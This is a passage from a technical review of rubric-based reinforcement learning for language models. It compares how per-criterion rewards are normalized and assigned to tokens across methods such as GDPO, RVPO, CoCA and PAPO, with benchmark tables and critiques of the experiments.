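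There is some evidence that a criterion's text is informative. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a network reads a prompt and a criterion and predicts how difficult the criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, including for rubrics it hasn't seen. But that network doesn't read partial responses, as a critic must. Reading each response once per criterion would also take a lot of compute, because the critic would need one pass for each of the judge's verdicts. If the whole rubric came before the response and the critic had numbered heads, it would need only one pass per response, but it would have to learn to match each head to the criterion at that position in the list. The work described above on language models with several value heads uses fixed sets of objectives, so it doesn't test either design.

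A critic can reduce variance only slightly at the start of a response, because the other responses in the group already provide a good baseline. If half of all responses meet a criterion, the verdict has a variance of 0.25. Using the average of the other 15 responses as the baseline raises the variance of the advantage to 0.267, so even a perfect critic would reduce it by only about 6 percent. A critic can help more later in the response. Once the model has written that limewater turns milky, an accurate critic predicts that the criterion will be met, so the remaining tokens get no further credit for it, whereas the group average is the same for every token.

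## Sending each criterion's advantage to the relevant tokens

Without a critic, GRPO and GDPO end with one number per response, and that number multiplies the gradient of every token in it.

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens starts with a good citation and ends with a bad conclusion, each 20 tokens long. Its advantage is +1 on the citation criterion and −1 on the conclusion criterion. The sum is 0, so the answer has no effect on the policy. If the training code instead applies each advantage only to the tokens that determined that criterion's score, the citation gets +1, the conclusion gets −1 and the 60 tokens between them get 0. The update then makes the citation more likely and the conclusion less likely.

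Over many samples, a summed advantage can still train the model both to cite well and to reach good conclusions, because good citations also appear in answers with good conclusions. But the signal for each token is noisy. If a rubric has ten active, uncorrelated criteria of equal weight and a token affects only one of them, the other nine contribute 90 percent of the variance in that token's advantage.

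### Splitting the total into budgets

*CoCA*, short for Criterion-Aware Credit Assignment, starts from the centred total, as in Dr. GRPO. The total splits exactly into one signed budget per criterion:

$$A_i = \sum_k A_{ik}, \qquad A_{ik} = \frac{w_k\left(c_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(c_k)\right)}{\sum_{l:\,w_l>0} w_l}$$

In the limewater group with equal weights, response A has budgets of +0.25 for the observation and −0.125 for the calcium carbonate, while response B has −0.25 and +0.375. Both total +0.125, but the separate budgets show which part of each answer earned the credit.

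Compared with centring alone, summed normalization divides every criterion's budget by the same extra factor, while separate normalization gives budgets of $w_k z_{ik}$. The size of each budget therefore depends on whether normalization comes before or after summing. Which tokens receive the budget is a separate choice.

The paper's first proposition describes the usual choice of spreading every budget evenly over the response. Only the sum of the budgets then affects the update, so non-zero budgets that add up to zero give no token any credit. This is what happened in the earlier group of three, where both orders of normalization gave every response zero. Placing the budgets on different tokens would produce an update from that group. But if both criteria depend on the same words, their credits go to the same tokens and still cancel.

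To find the relevant tokens, CoCA runs the finished response through the policy with the original prompt and again with one criterion added to the prompt. At each position it compares the two probability distributions for the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{ik,t}$, which is zero when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds 0.69. A high value marks a point where knowing the criterion would have changed the model's prediction. The divergences become weights:

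$$\omega_{ik,t} = T_i\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ik,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{ik,u}}}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_k A_{ik}\,\omega_{ik,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the response. The weights average 1, so each criterion keeps its total advantage and its sign. The parameter β sets how concentrated the credit is. A token with the highest possible divergence gets 32 times the weight of a token with none in medicine (β = 5) and 8 times in science (β = 3). If the relevant tokens in the citation example had three times the weight of the others, the citation would get +1.43 per token, the conclusion −1.43 and the rest 0.

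To save computation, the method places only the two largest budgets of each response, by absolute size, and spreads the others evenly.

### How much CoCA gained

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical and scientific questions, with groups of eight and about 7.5 criteria per question. The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks for the main baselines and two altered versions of the method.

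| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.3 |
| Imitating its own predictions with the rubric in the prompt | 50.4 |
| Centred total, spread evenly | 60.3 |
| CoRT, which spreads the total unevenly | 60.7 |
| POW3R, which adjusts the criterion weights | 61.1 |
| HeRL, which guides sampling with unmet criteria | 61.4 |
| CoCA with one set of token weights for all criteria | 61.7 |
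| CoCA with shuffled token weights | 53.1 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |

If CoCA spreads each criterion's advantage evenly across tokens, it is identical to training on the centred total. The whole gain of 4.2 points therefore comes from sending each advantage to the relevant tokens, not from normalizing each criterion separately, which the experiments didn't do.

The gain is large compared with the variation between training runs. Across three seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.17 points with CoCA and 0.24 with the centred total. When a different judge scored the same responses, the gain was 3.4 points. The gain was 4.1 points on Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

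CoCA's improvement in medicine may come partly from length, since its medical answers became much longer than the baseline's and had more room to meet criteria. Its science answers ended up shorter, and the average gain there was about 2.5 points, compared with about 5.5 in medicine.

CoCA also improved performance on some criteria while harming it less on others. On the medical test questions, training on the centred total led the model to meet 36.7 percent of the criteria it had failed before training and to fail 10.8 percent of those it had met. With CoCA, the figures were 46.3 and 8.6 percent.

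Keeping the criteria separate matters, as does choosing the right tokens. With one set of token weights for all criteria, every token's advantage has the same sign as the total, and the gain falls to 1.4 points. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for training video models, has the same limit. It applies GDPO and then gives more of the resulting advantage to tokens that carry evidence, so if that advantage is zero, every token's advantage is zero too.

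### Credit up to the deciding sentence

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, combine separate normalization with a simpler rule for placement. They train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using rubrics with about seven items each. When the judge scores an item, it also quotes the sentence that decided the verdict. The item's advantage then applies to every token up to the end of that sentence:

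$$A_{i,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_i^{\text{answer}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \rho_k\, z_{ik}\, M_{ik,t}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{answer}}$ is the normalized score for a correct final answer, which applies to the whole response. The factor $\rho_k$ is the item's share of the total weight, and $M_{ik,t}$ is 1 for tokens up to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 after it.

The policy gradient justifies this rule. Once nothing later in the response can reverse an item's verdict, the item's advantage is the same whatever the model writes next, so its contribution to the gradient from later tokens averages to zero. Leaving out those tokens therefore removes noise without changing the expected update. CoCA's weights do change the expected update, because they also differ among tokens written before the verdict is settled.

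The rule separates criteria only partly. In the citation example, ignoring the item weights and the answer term, the citation's advantage of +1 applies to the first 20 tokens and the conclusion's −1 applies to all 100. The citation's tokens therefore get a total of 0, and the tokens after them get −1. Training makes the bad conclusion less likely but doesn't reinforce the good citation.

Tian and colleagues compared three versions using the average of four scores on general and academic questions about images. Rewarding only the final answer gave 66.25. Adding the rubric to the reward before normalizing gave 67.74, and normalizing each item separately with the placement rule gave 68.04. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a rubric. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the last 0.30 points reflect the combined effect of separate normalization and placement.

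Other differences between the two versions make that gap even harder to interpret. The judge could write only 8 tokens per rubric verdict in the summed version but up to 8,192 in the per-criterion version, which may have changed the verdicts. The summed version counted a failed judge call as zero, while the per-criterion version left it out of the statistics. The per-criterion formula also gives advantages a standard deviation of about 0.53 for seven equally weighted, uncorrelated items that cover the whole response, compared with 1 for summed normalization. With one training seed, a gap of 0.30 is weak evidence for either change.

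### Separate normalization or placement?

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by adding the two changes one at a time. It keeps GDPO's advantage for each reward and changes only how that advantage is distributed over the tokens. Its method, MRTPO, also measures a token's relevance to a reward by comparing the policy's predictions under two prompts. One prompt contains the information behind every reward, such as a format rule or a reference answer, and the other leaves out the information for that reward. Every token gets a minimum share of each advantage.

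The table gives average accuracy in percent. The tool-calling rows cover two parts of the same benchmark.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Instruction following, 4 billion | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
| Instruction following, 7 billion | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |
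| Tool calling, non-live, 1.5 billion | 78.04 | 79.30 | 80.05 |
| Tool calling, live, 1.5 billion | 64.80 | 67.05 | 68.66 |

Normalizing rewards separately (GRPO to GDPO) adds between 0.13 and 2.25 points, and sending each advantage to the relevant tokens (GDPO to MRTPO) adds between 0.69 and 1.61. Instruction following is the closest of these tasks to a rubric, since each prompt has 5 to 13 yes-or-no constraints. On that task, separate normalization added only 0.25 and 0.13 points, well within the variation between seeds. Sending advantages to the relevant tokens added 1.17 and 0.69 points, though the 0.69-point gain is about as large as the variation between seeds.

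For database queries, the placement step uses the reference query to find the relevant tokens, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. For instruction following, the placement step uses only constraints already in the prompt.

*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar result with a different method. Its 4-billion-parameter model takes a product listing, generates reasoning about it, and then predicts the packaged weight, the dimensions and whether the product folds. The method measures the attention from the tokens of each predicted value to each sentence of the reasoning. It then gives each sentence the advantage of the component or components most closely tied to it. Adding this to GDPO lowered the relative error in weight from 26.2 to 25.0 percent and in dimensions from 20.5 to 19.7 percent. The F1 score for foldability rose from 88.3 to 91.9.

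On photographs of food, GDPO without placement had an average error of 38.7 percent across three nutrients, worse than GRPO's 35.0 percent. GRPO with AnchorCredit reached 33.1 percent. That version also normalizes each nutrient separately, but then places each advantage on the relevant tokens. Separate normalization can therefore accompany a better result on this task, although it hurt when every token got the summed advantage.

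The tokens that a program checks may be the wrong ones to credit. In an ablation by Li and colleagues, sending component advantages only to the predicted values left the error in weight at 30.8 percent, almost the same as GRPO's 30.9 percent. Sending them only to the reasoning sentences lowered it to 25.3 percent, because the model had largely determined the value before it wrote the number.

### Criteria that have no location

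Sending advantages to the relevant tokens is easiest when each score applies to a separate part of the output. *GenRubric* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, so each rubric item is a separate span of tokens and gets its own reward. AnchorCredit needs a predicted value that software can find, which most rubric criteria for essays or medical answers don't have.

Some criteria, such as a friendly tone, depend on every sentence of the response, so spreading their advantage evenly is reasonable. Tian and colleagues also spread a criterion's advantage evenly when they can't match the judge's quotation to the response. CoCA's weights become roughly equal when a criterion changes all of the model's predictions by about the same amount. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, gives credit to the steps that each criterion cites. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality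 of the cited steps.

Omissions are harder to assign to tokens. In the limewater group, B never mentions that the limewater turns milky, so a judge asked to quote the sentence responsible for the failure has nothing to quote. CoCA could still identify a useful location, because the criterion might change the model's predictions most where the missing observation would have fitted. The negative budget would then go to the tokens B wrote there instead, which might form a correct sentence about calcium carbonate.

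The relevance estimates are also imprecise. *CoCA* used GPT-6 Astra to mark the relevant words in 1,000 criterion-response pairs. The average divergence was higher on the marked words in 98.8 percent of pairs, but at least twice as high in only 47.0 percent of the medical pairs and 61.6 percent of the scientific ones. Even a doubling may move little credit, since in medicine, raising the divergence from 0.05 to 0.10 increases a token's weight by only 28 percent. Some of the divergence may also be unrelated to the criterion. *CoCA* compares a plain prompt with one that has a criterion added, and Zhai and colleagues avoid this comparison because the extra text can itself change the predictions.

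Randomly shuffling CoCA's weights among tokens left the model 2.2 points worse than before training, which shows how much harm bad placement can do. Each token's weight averages 1 over all possible shuffles, so apart from clipping, the expected update is the same as when the advantage is spread evenly. The damage must therefore come mostly from noise. Real placement errors are unlikely to be this random, but a consistent error wouldn't average out.

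AnchorCredit reduces such errors by using the ordinary response advantage when no component stands out. On responses written by GPT-5, the main component it chose for a sentence matched another model's label 92.3 percent of the time with this safeguard and 84.3 percent without it. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to decide what to remember about each user, adjusts the credit of individual tokens only in successful attempts. It gives every token in a failed attempt the same advantage, because a wrong attribution there could penalize correct tokens.

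The amount of extra computation depends on how the method finds the tokens. CoCA needs up to two extra passes through the policy per response, which made each training step 3.8 percent longer. AnchorCredit's extra pass took 13.45 percent of the step time. MRTPO needs one pass for each reward and one shared by all rewards, so a prompt with 13 constraints needs 14 passes per response.

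## Experiments that compare the two orders

When to normalize is a separate choice from which parts of the response an advantage applies to. Experiments that mainly vary when to normalize mostly use two or three rewards computed by a program, and fewer use rubrics.

### Tool calls

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model picks a software function and fills in its parameters. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and measures how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match the correct ones. The format reward is 0 or 1. The table gives average accuracy on BFCL-v3, a public set of function-calling tasks, followed by the share of correctly formatted outputs. Results for the trained models are averages over five runs.

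| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.88% / 4.74% | 30.18% / 76.33% | 32.81% / 80.66% |
| 3 billion | 31.90% / 58.37% | 39.20% / 81.64% | 40.87% / 82.23% |

The smaller model gained most on the benchmark's "live" tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.63 to 55.36 percent. Its accuracy on multi-turn tasks stayed between 2 and 3 percent with both methods.

The format reward's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, but the correctness reward's can reach 3, so correctness can count for several times as much in a raw sum. The runs that only centred the total ended with no correctly formatted outputs, but their correctness reward rose as high as GDPO's and higher than GRPO's.

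Centring alone gives the two rewards the same relative weights within a group as GRPO does, so the imbalance within groups can't explain why GRPO learned the format, but the balance between groups might. If four responses have equally good calls and only two have the right format, GRPO gives them advantages of ±1, as large as in a group where two responses earn 3 for correctness and two earn −3. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second. If this is the reason, dividing the correctness reward by six before adding the two rewards would be a much simpler fix than GDPO, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying it.

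*RVPO* repeats the experiment with the same training recipe and five runs per method. Its scores are higher because they cover only three categories of function call. With the smaller model, GDPO averaged 71.9 percent and GRPO 70.4. With the larger one, they averaged 80.7 and 80.3. Results varied between runs by about 0.4 points, so GDPO's advantage is clear with the smaller model but could be chance with the larger one. Under GRPO, the format reward only began to improve around step 25. Under GDPO, it improved earlier but levelled off before every output complied. It rose faster still with the soft minimum, but accuracy was no better than GDPO's, at 71.9 percent for the smaller model and 80.4 for the larger.

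### Mathematics and code

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems. They used the same correctness and length rewards as in their weight experiments, weighted equally. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, with accuracy first, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
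| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.7% / 63.1% | 51.8% / 4.0% | 55.0% / 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 68.0% / 54.2% | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.9% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 71.8% / 33.4% | 70.6% / 1.2% | 70.9% / 0.3% |

GDPO had fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four. GRPO was more accurate with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH (94.1 against 93.9 percent) and OlympiadBench (60.2 against 59.7), and with the Qwen model on AMC (85.2 against 84.3) and Minerva (52.4 against 51.9).

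Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from the smallest model. On that model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's was still rising, so the final scores compare a run that was getting worse with one that wasn't. It would be a real benefit if GDPO prevented such declines, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for mathematics, so this one may have been due to chance.

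The shorter responses fit the theory, because separate normalization gives extra weight to criteria the model has nearly mastered, and nearly every response was soon within the length limit. A higher length weight in the summed reward might also have shortened responses, but it would be less likely to explain the gain in accuracy, since pressure to be brief usually lowers accuracy.

The programming experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model and 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of test cases passed. The second was for staying within the length limit while passing every test, and a third, in some runs, was for code that runs without errors. Averaged over four benchmarks, the results were:

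| Rewards used in training | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Test cases passed | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Two | Responses over length | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Two | Programs with errors | 21.0% | 19.6% |
| Three | Test cases passed | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Three | Responses over length | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Three | Programs with errors | 14.2% | 12.8% |

Adding a third reward didn't increase GDPO's lead over GRPO on the main goal, passing tests, even though the number of distinct advantages grows faster under GDPO as rewards are added. With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks. With three, GRPO was slightly ahead on two of them and tied on a third. GDPO instead led on response length, where it had hardly any lead with two rewards.

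### Rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria

*RVPO* provides the most direct test on rubrics, because it gives each criterion its own reward. It uses medical prompts and rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues created, with 5 to 17 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes trained for 300 steps, with 96 prompts per step and groups of 16, and each method had five runs.

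The test was HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical questions. The table gives each method's average score and standard deviation across runs. The best checkpoint is the highest-scoring of six saved during a run, and the final one is from step 300. "Single rating" means the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Model and checkpoint | Single rating | Summed rubric | GDPO | RVPO |
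|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, best | 0.167 ± 0.008 | 0.179 ± 0.007 | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.005 |
| 3 billion, final | 0.072 ± 0.013 | 0.064 ± 0.043 | 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.154 ± 0.020 |
| 7 billion, best | 0.196 ± 0.022 | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.214 ± 0.010 |
| 7 billion, final | 0.160 ± 0.036 | 0.035 ± 0.044 | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.152 ± 0.040 |
| 14 billion, best | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.232 ± 0.006 | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.254 ± 0.017 |
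| 14 billion, final | 0.143 ± 0.117 | 0.039 ± 0.078 | 0.042 ± 0.084 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

At the best checkpoint, GDPO did no better than the summed rubric at any model size. The two tied at 3 billion parameters, and GDPO scored 0.021 lower at 7 billion and 0.025 lower at 14 billion. The gap at 7 billion is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at 14 billion is less than twice its standard error because one or more GDPO runs did much worse than the others.

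The final checkpoints are harder to interpret because most of the runs had deteriorated badly by then. At 14 billion parameters, the standard deviation is exactly twice the mean for both GDPO and the summed rubric. Four runs at zero and one at about 0.2 would produce these figures, so each mean probably comes from a single run that still scored above zero. The only sizeable difference between the two methods is at 3 billion, where GDPO leads by 0.047, which is less than twice the standard error of that difference.

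A developer would normally keep the best checkpoint, so the decline matters less. But the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint on the same HealthBench questions that they used to report its score. This inflates every method's score, especially for methods with erratic runs, because the highest of six scores is further above the average when the scores vary widely.

RVPO also normalizes each criterion separately, yet it avoided most of the decline. How the normalized scores are combined therefore seems to matter more here than the order of calculation. At the best checkpoint, though, RVPO barely beat the summed rubric for the two smaller model sizes. The researchers had also tuned its risk coefficient on HealthBench itself, using the 7-billion-parameter model, and chose the setting that held up best at the end of training.

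At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's best checkpoints averaged 43.1 percent on communication quality but 12.3 percent on completeness. *RVPO* treats this imbalance as evidence of constraint neglect. It doesn't give the same five-run breakdown for the summed rubric, so the imbalance may have little to do with the order of normalization.

A second set of runs used science rubrics and tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. The summed rubric's best checkpoints scored 34.3, 34.3 and 40.4 percent at the three sizes, compared with 30.8, 32.3 and 39.4 percent for GDPO. Because the test is so small, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and each method had only one run per size. Rubrics also train models to write good explanations, which multiple-choice accuracy measures only indirectly.

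### What changed when the weights came last

The two methods in the HealthBench comparison differ in their effective weights as well as in the order of calculation. The summed rubric kept its declared weights, but the GDPO runs applied the weights before normalization, which cancelled them.

An appendix to *RVPO* reports what happened when the weights came after normalization. Each method had one run with the 7-billion-parameter model.

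| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rubric | 0.221 | 0.102 |
| GDPO, weights before normalization | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| GDPO, weights after normalization | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| RVPO, weights before normalization | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| RVPO, weights after normalization | 0.192 | 0.078 |

With its weights intact, GDPO closed about two thirds of its deficit at the best checkpoint, and its score did not decline by the end. Its final score of 0.213 was also far above the average of the five unweighted runs, which was 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.026. Losing the weights could therefore explain much of GDPO's poor result in the main comparison.

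One run isn't enough to show that correctly weighted GDPO prevents the decline, especially as the same change in weighting made RVPO worse. Final scores also vary a lot between runs. The summed rubric's single run ended at 0.102, while its five later runs averaged 0.035. Repeating correctly weighted GDPO over five runs would show whether the result holds. Even in the one favorable run, GDPO's best checkpoint only equalled the summed rubric's five-run average.

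### An answer check and a rubric score

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a yes-or-no check of the final answer with a rubric score for the reasoning. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, rates each mathematical solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization, normalizes the answer reward over the whole group and the rubric score over the correct responses only, then adds the results with equal weight. The rubric part is zero for wrong responses.

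The main results compare PAPO with training on the answer reward alone. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, using averages over three runs. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3 percent on OlympiadBench with PAPO and 46.3 percent with the answer reward alone. But the baseline didn't use the rubric, so these results mainly show that the rubric helped.

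An ablation on the same model comes closer to comparing the two orders. One version multiplied the two rewards and normalized the product, and another normalized both rewards over the whole group.

| Training signal | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 46.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 80.2% |
| Product, normalized once | 46.7% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 80.2% |
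| Both normalized over the whole group | 49.6% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 81.2% |
| PAPO | 51.3% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 82.3% |

If every answer in a group is correct, the product equals the rubric score, and normalizing it gives the same advantages as PAPO. The formulas therefore don't support Tan and colleagues' argument that a single normalization leaves almost no signal when all the responses are correct and have similar rubric scores. The difference has to come from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

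In this example, a group of eight responses has four wrong answers, two correct answers with a rubric score of 0.5, and two correct answers with a rubric score of 1. The table also includes a version that Tan and colleagues don't report. This version sums the answer reward and the rubric score of correct responses before normalizing.

| Response | Product | Sum | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
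| Correct, rubric score 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.70 | 0.00 |
| Correct, rubric score 1 | +1.51 | +1.26 | +2.00 |

PAPO puts much more weight on the quality of the reasoning. The advantage of a flawless solution is 2.00 higher than that of an imperfect one, compared with 1.21 for the product and 0.56 for the sum. Raising the rubric's weight in the sum would narrow this difference but not close it. Under the sum, the gap between an imperfect correct solution and a wrong one is always larger than the gap between a flawless solution and an imperfect correct one. PAPO can reverse that because it compares correct solutions only with one another on the rubric.

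Under PAPO, this stronger competition can rank a correct response below a wrong one if the group is large enough. In a group of 16 with eight correct responses, a correct response with a lower rubric score than the other seven gets an advantage of −1.65, while the wrong responses get −1.00. This can't happen in the groups of four and eight that Tan and colleagues used.

Another test replaced the rubric score with response length. When it compared length only among correct responses, accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 47.0 percent and ended at 40.5 percent. When it compared length among all responses, accuracy peaked at 43.1 percent and fell to 1.7 percent. Both versions normalized the two rewards separately, so separate normalization alone did not protect against a reward that a model can exploit. Restricting the comparison to correct responses limited the loss of accuracy, much as the conditioned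 length reward did in GDPO's mathematics runs.

### Captions scored on three qualities

The largest reported benefit of separate normalization comes from image captioning. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three rewards between 0 and 1. The first, precision, is the share of the claims in the model's caption that are correct and refer to something one could point at in the image. The second, recall, is the share of the facts in a reference caption that the model's caption covers. The third rewards clear, fluent and coherent language, and is zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

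All three rewards had equal weights in the ablation. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps a model answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed normalization | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
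| Separate normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Summed normalization left the model worse than before training on all three tests. Ye and colleagues don't report how much scores vary from run to run, but their other ablations give some indication. In four runs with looser upper limits on length, DCScore ranged from 54.0 to 55.4, while CapArena ranged from −72.0 to −36.7. The 14-point gap in DCScore is therefore much more convincing than the gap in CapArena.

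The order of calculation should matter most for graded rewards like these, since their spreads can differ by more than those of yes-or-no criteria in the same group. Ye and colleagues attribute the summed run's failure to signals that can't be separated once they are added together. Since the captions were short, a simpler explanation is possible: precision had too much effective weight, because a caption with few claims contains few errors. When Ye and colleagues kept separate normalization but removed the length rule, captions were even shorter, at 81 on average, and DCScore fell to 39.0. Better weights might therefore have prevented the summed run's failure.

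For their main results, Ye and colleagues used weights of 0.1 for precision and 0.3 for each of the other two rewards because these worked better with separate normalization. They don't report tuning the weights for the summed reward.

### What else differs between the methods

Untuned weights are a problem in most of these experiments. Equal weights set different priorities in a raw sum than they do after each reward is normalized, so a comparison at equal weights also compares two sets of priorities. Tool calling and captioning, where GDPO gained most, combine rewards with different ranges or different kinds of scores. In the HealthBench study, whose criteria are all yes-or-no, the two methods had different weights, because the summed rubric kept its weights and GDPO lost them.

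The methods also produce advantages of different sizes. GDPO's batch step keeps the overall spread of its advantages constant, while the spread of GRPO's advantages shrinks as more groups have no differences in reward. Liu and colleagues discarded those groups in the mathematics runs, which removes most of this discrepancy. The tool-calling settings list no such filter. PAPO's advantages in the group of eight have a standard deviation of 1.22, compared with 1 for the product. Adam cancels a constant factor in the advantages, but not a change in the relative weight of groups.

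Several comparisons change something besides the order. PAPO also changes which responses it compares on the rubric. The 0.30-point gain that Tian and colleagues measured on image questions also reflects a change in which tokens get credit.

No model in these studies has more than 14 billion parameters. Larger models may meet more of the easy criteria from the start, which would leave fewer active criteria and more rare failures, where the two orders differ most.

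The tests also sometimes resemble the training rewards. DCScore, like Ye and colleagues' rewards, breaks captions into small claims and has a model check them. HealthBench also uses a language model to grade answers, although its criteria differ from those used in training. A method that exploits biases in language-model judges could score well on both the reward and the test. This is less of a concern for tool calling, mathematics and code, where programs check most of the results.

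### A matched summed reward

A fairer baseline would keep the summed reward but match GDPO in everything except the balance between criteria. For each group, the training code would compute the advantages both ways and give the summed version the spread of the separate one:

$$A_i^{\text{matched}} = \left(R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)\right)\,\frac{\mathrm{std}(A^{\text{separate}})}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GDPO's batch step would follow in both cases. In the limewater group, the matched advantages are +0.53 for A, B and C and −1.59 for D, compared with +0.42, +0.73, +0.42 and −1.58 under separate normalization. The updates would then have the same size, so any difference in the results would come from the higher advantage that separate normalization gives B over A and C. If all the totals in a group are equal, the matched advantages are set to zero, because there is no difference between the totals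 to scale up.

A second baseline would test whether the benefit comes from better average weights. It would divide each reward by its typical standard deviation within a group, measured over many prompts, and then add:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\bar\sigma_k}\,c_{ik}$$

Here $\bar\sigma_k$ stays fixed across prompts, while GDPO uses a new $\sigma_k$ for every group. If this version did as well as GDPO on tool calling or captioning, GDPO's gain would come from correcting the scales, which a designer can do by hand. If GDPO still did better, adjusting the weights for each group would have some benefit beyond correcting the scales. The fixed scaling that Ichihara and colleagues tried in translation is close to this baseline, and it did nearly as well as MO-GRPO.

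For rubrics, the second baseline would need one typical standard deviation for each category of criteria, because the criteria change with the prompt. The first baseline doesn't require grouping criteria into categories.

Both would need more runs than most of these studies had. At 14 billion parameters, the HealthBench gap between GDPO and the summed rubric was 0.025. Given the spreads *RVPO* reports, an experiment would need about 14 runs of each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Each run takes about eight hours on eight H100 processors, so the two methods together would take roughly nine days of continuous training.
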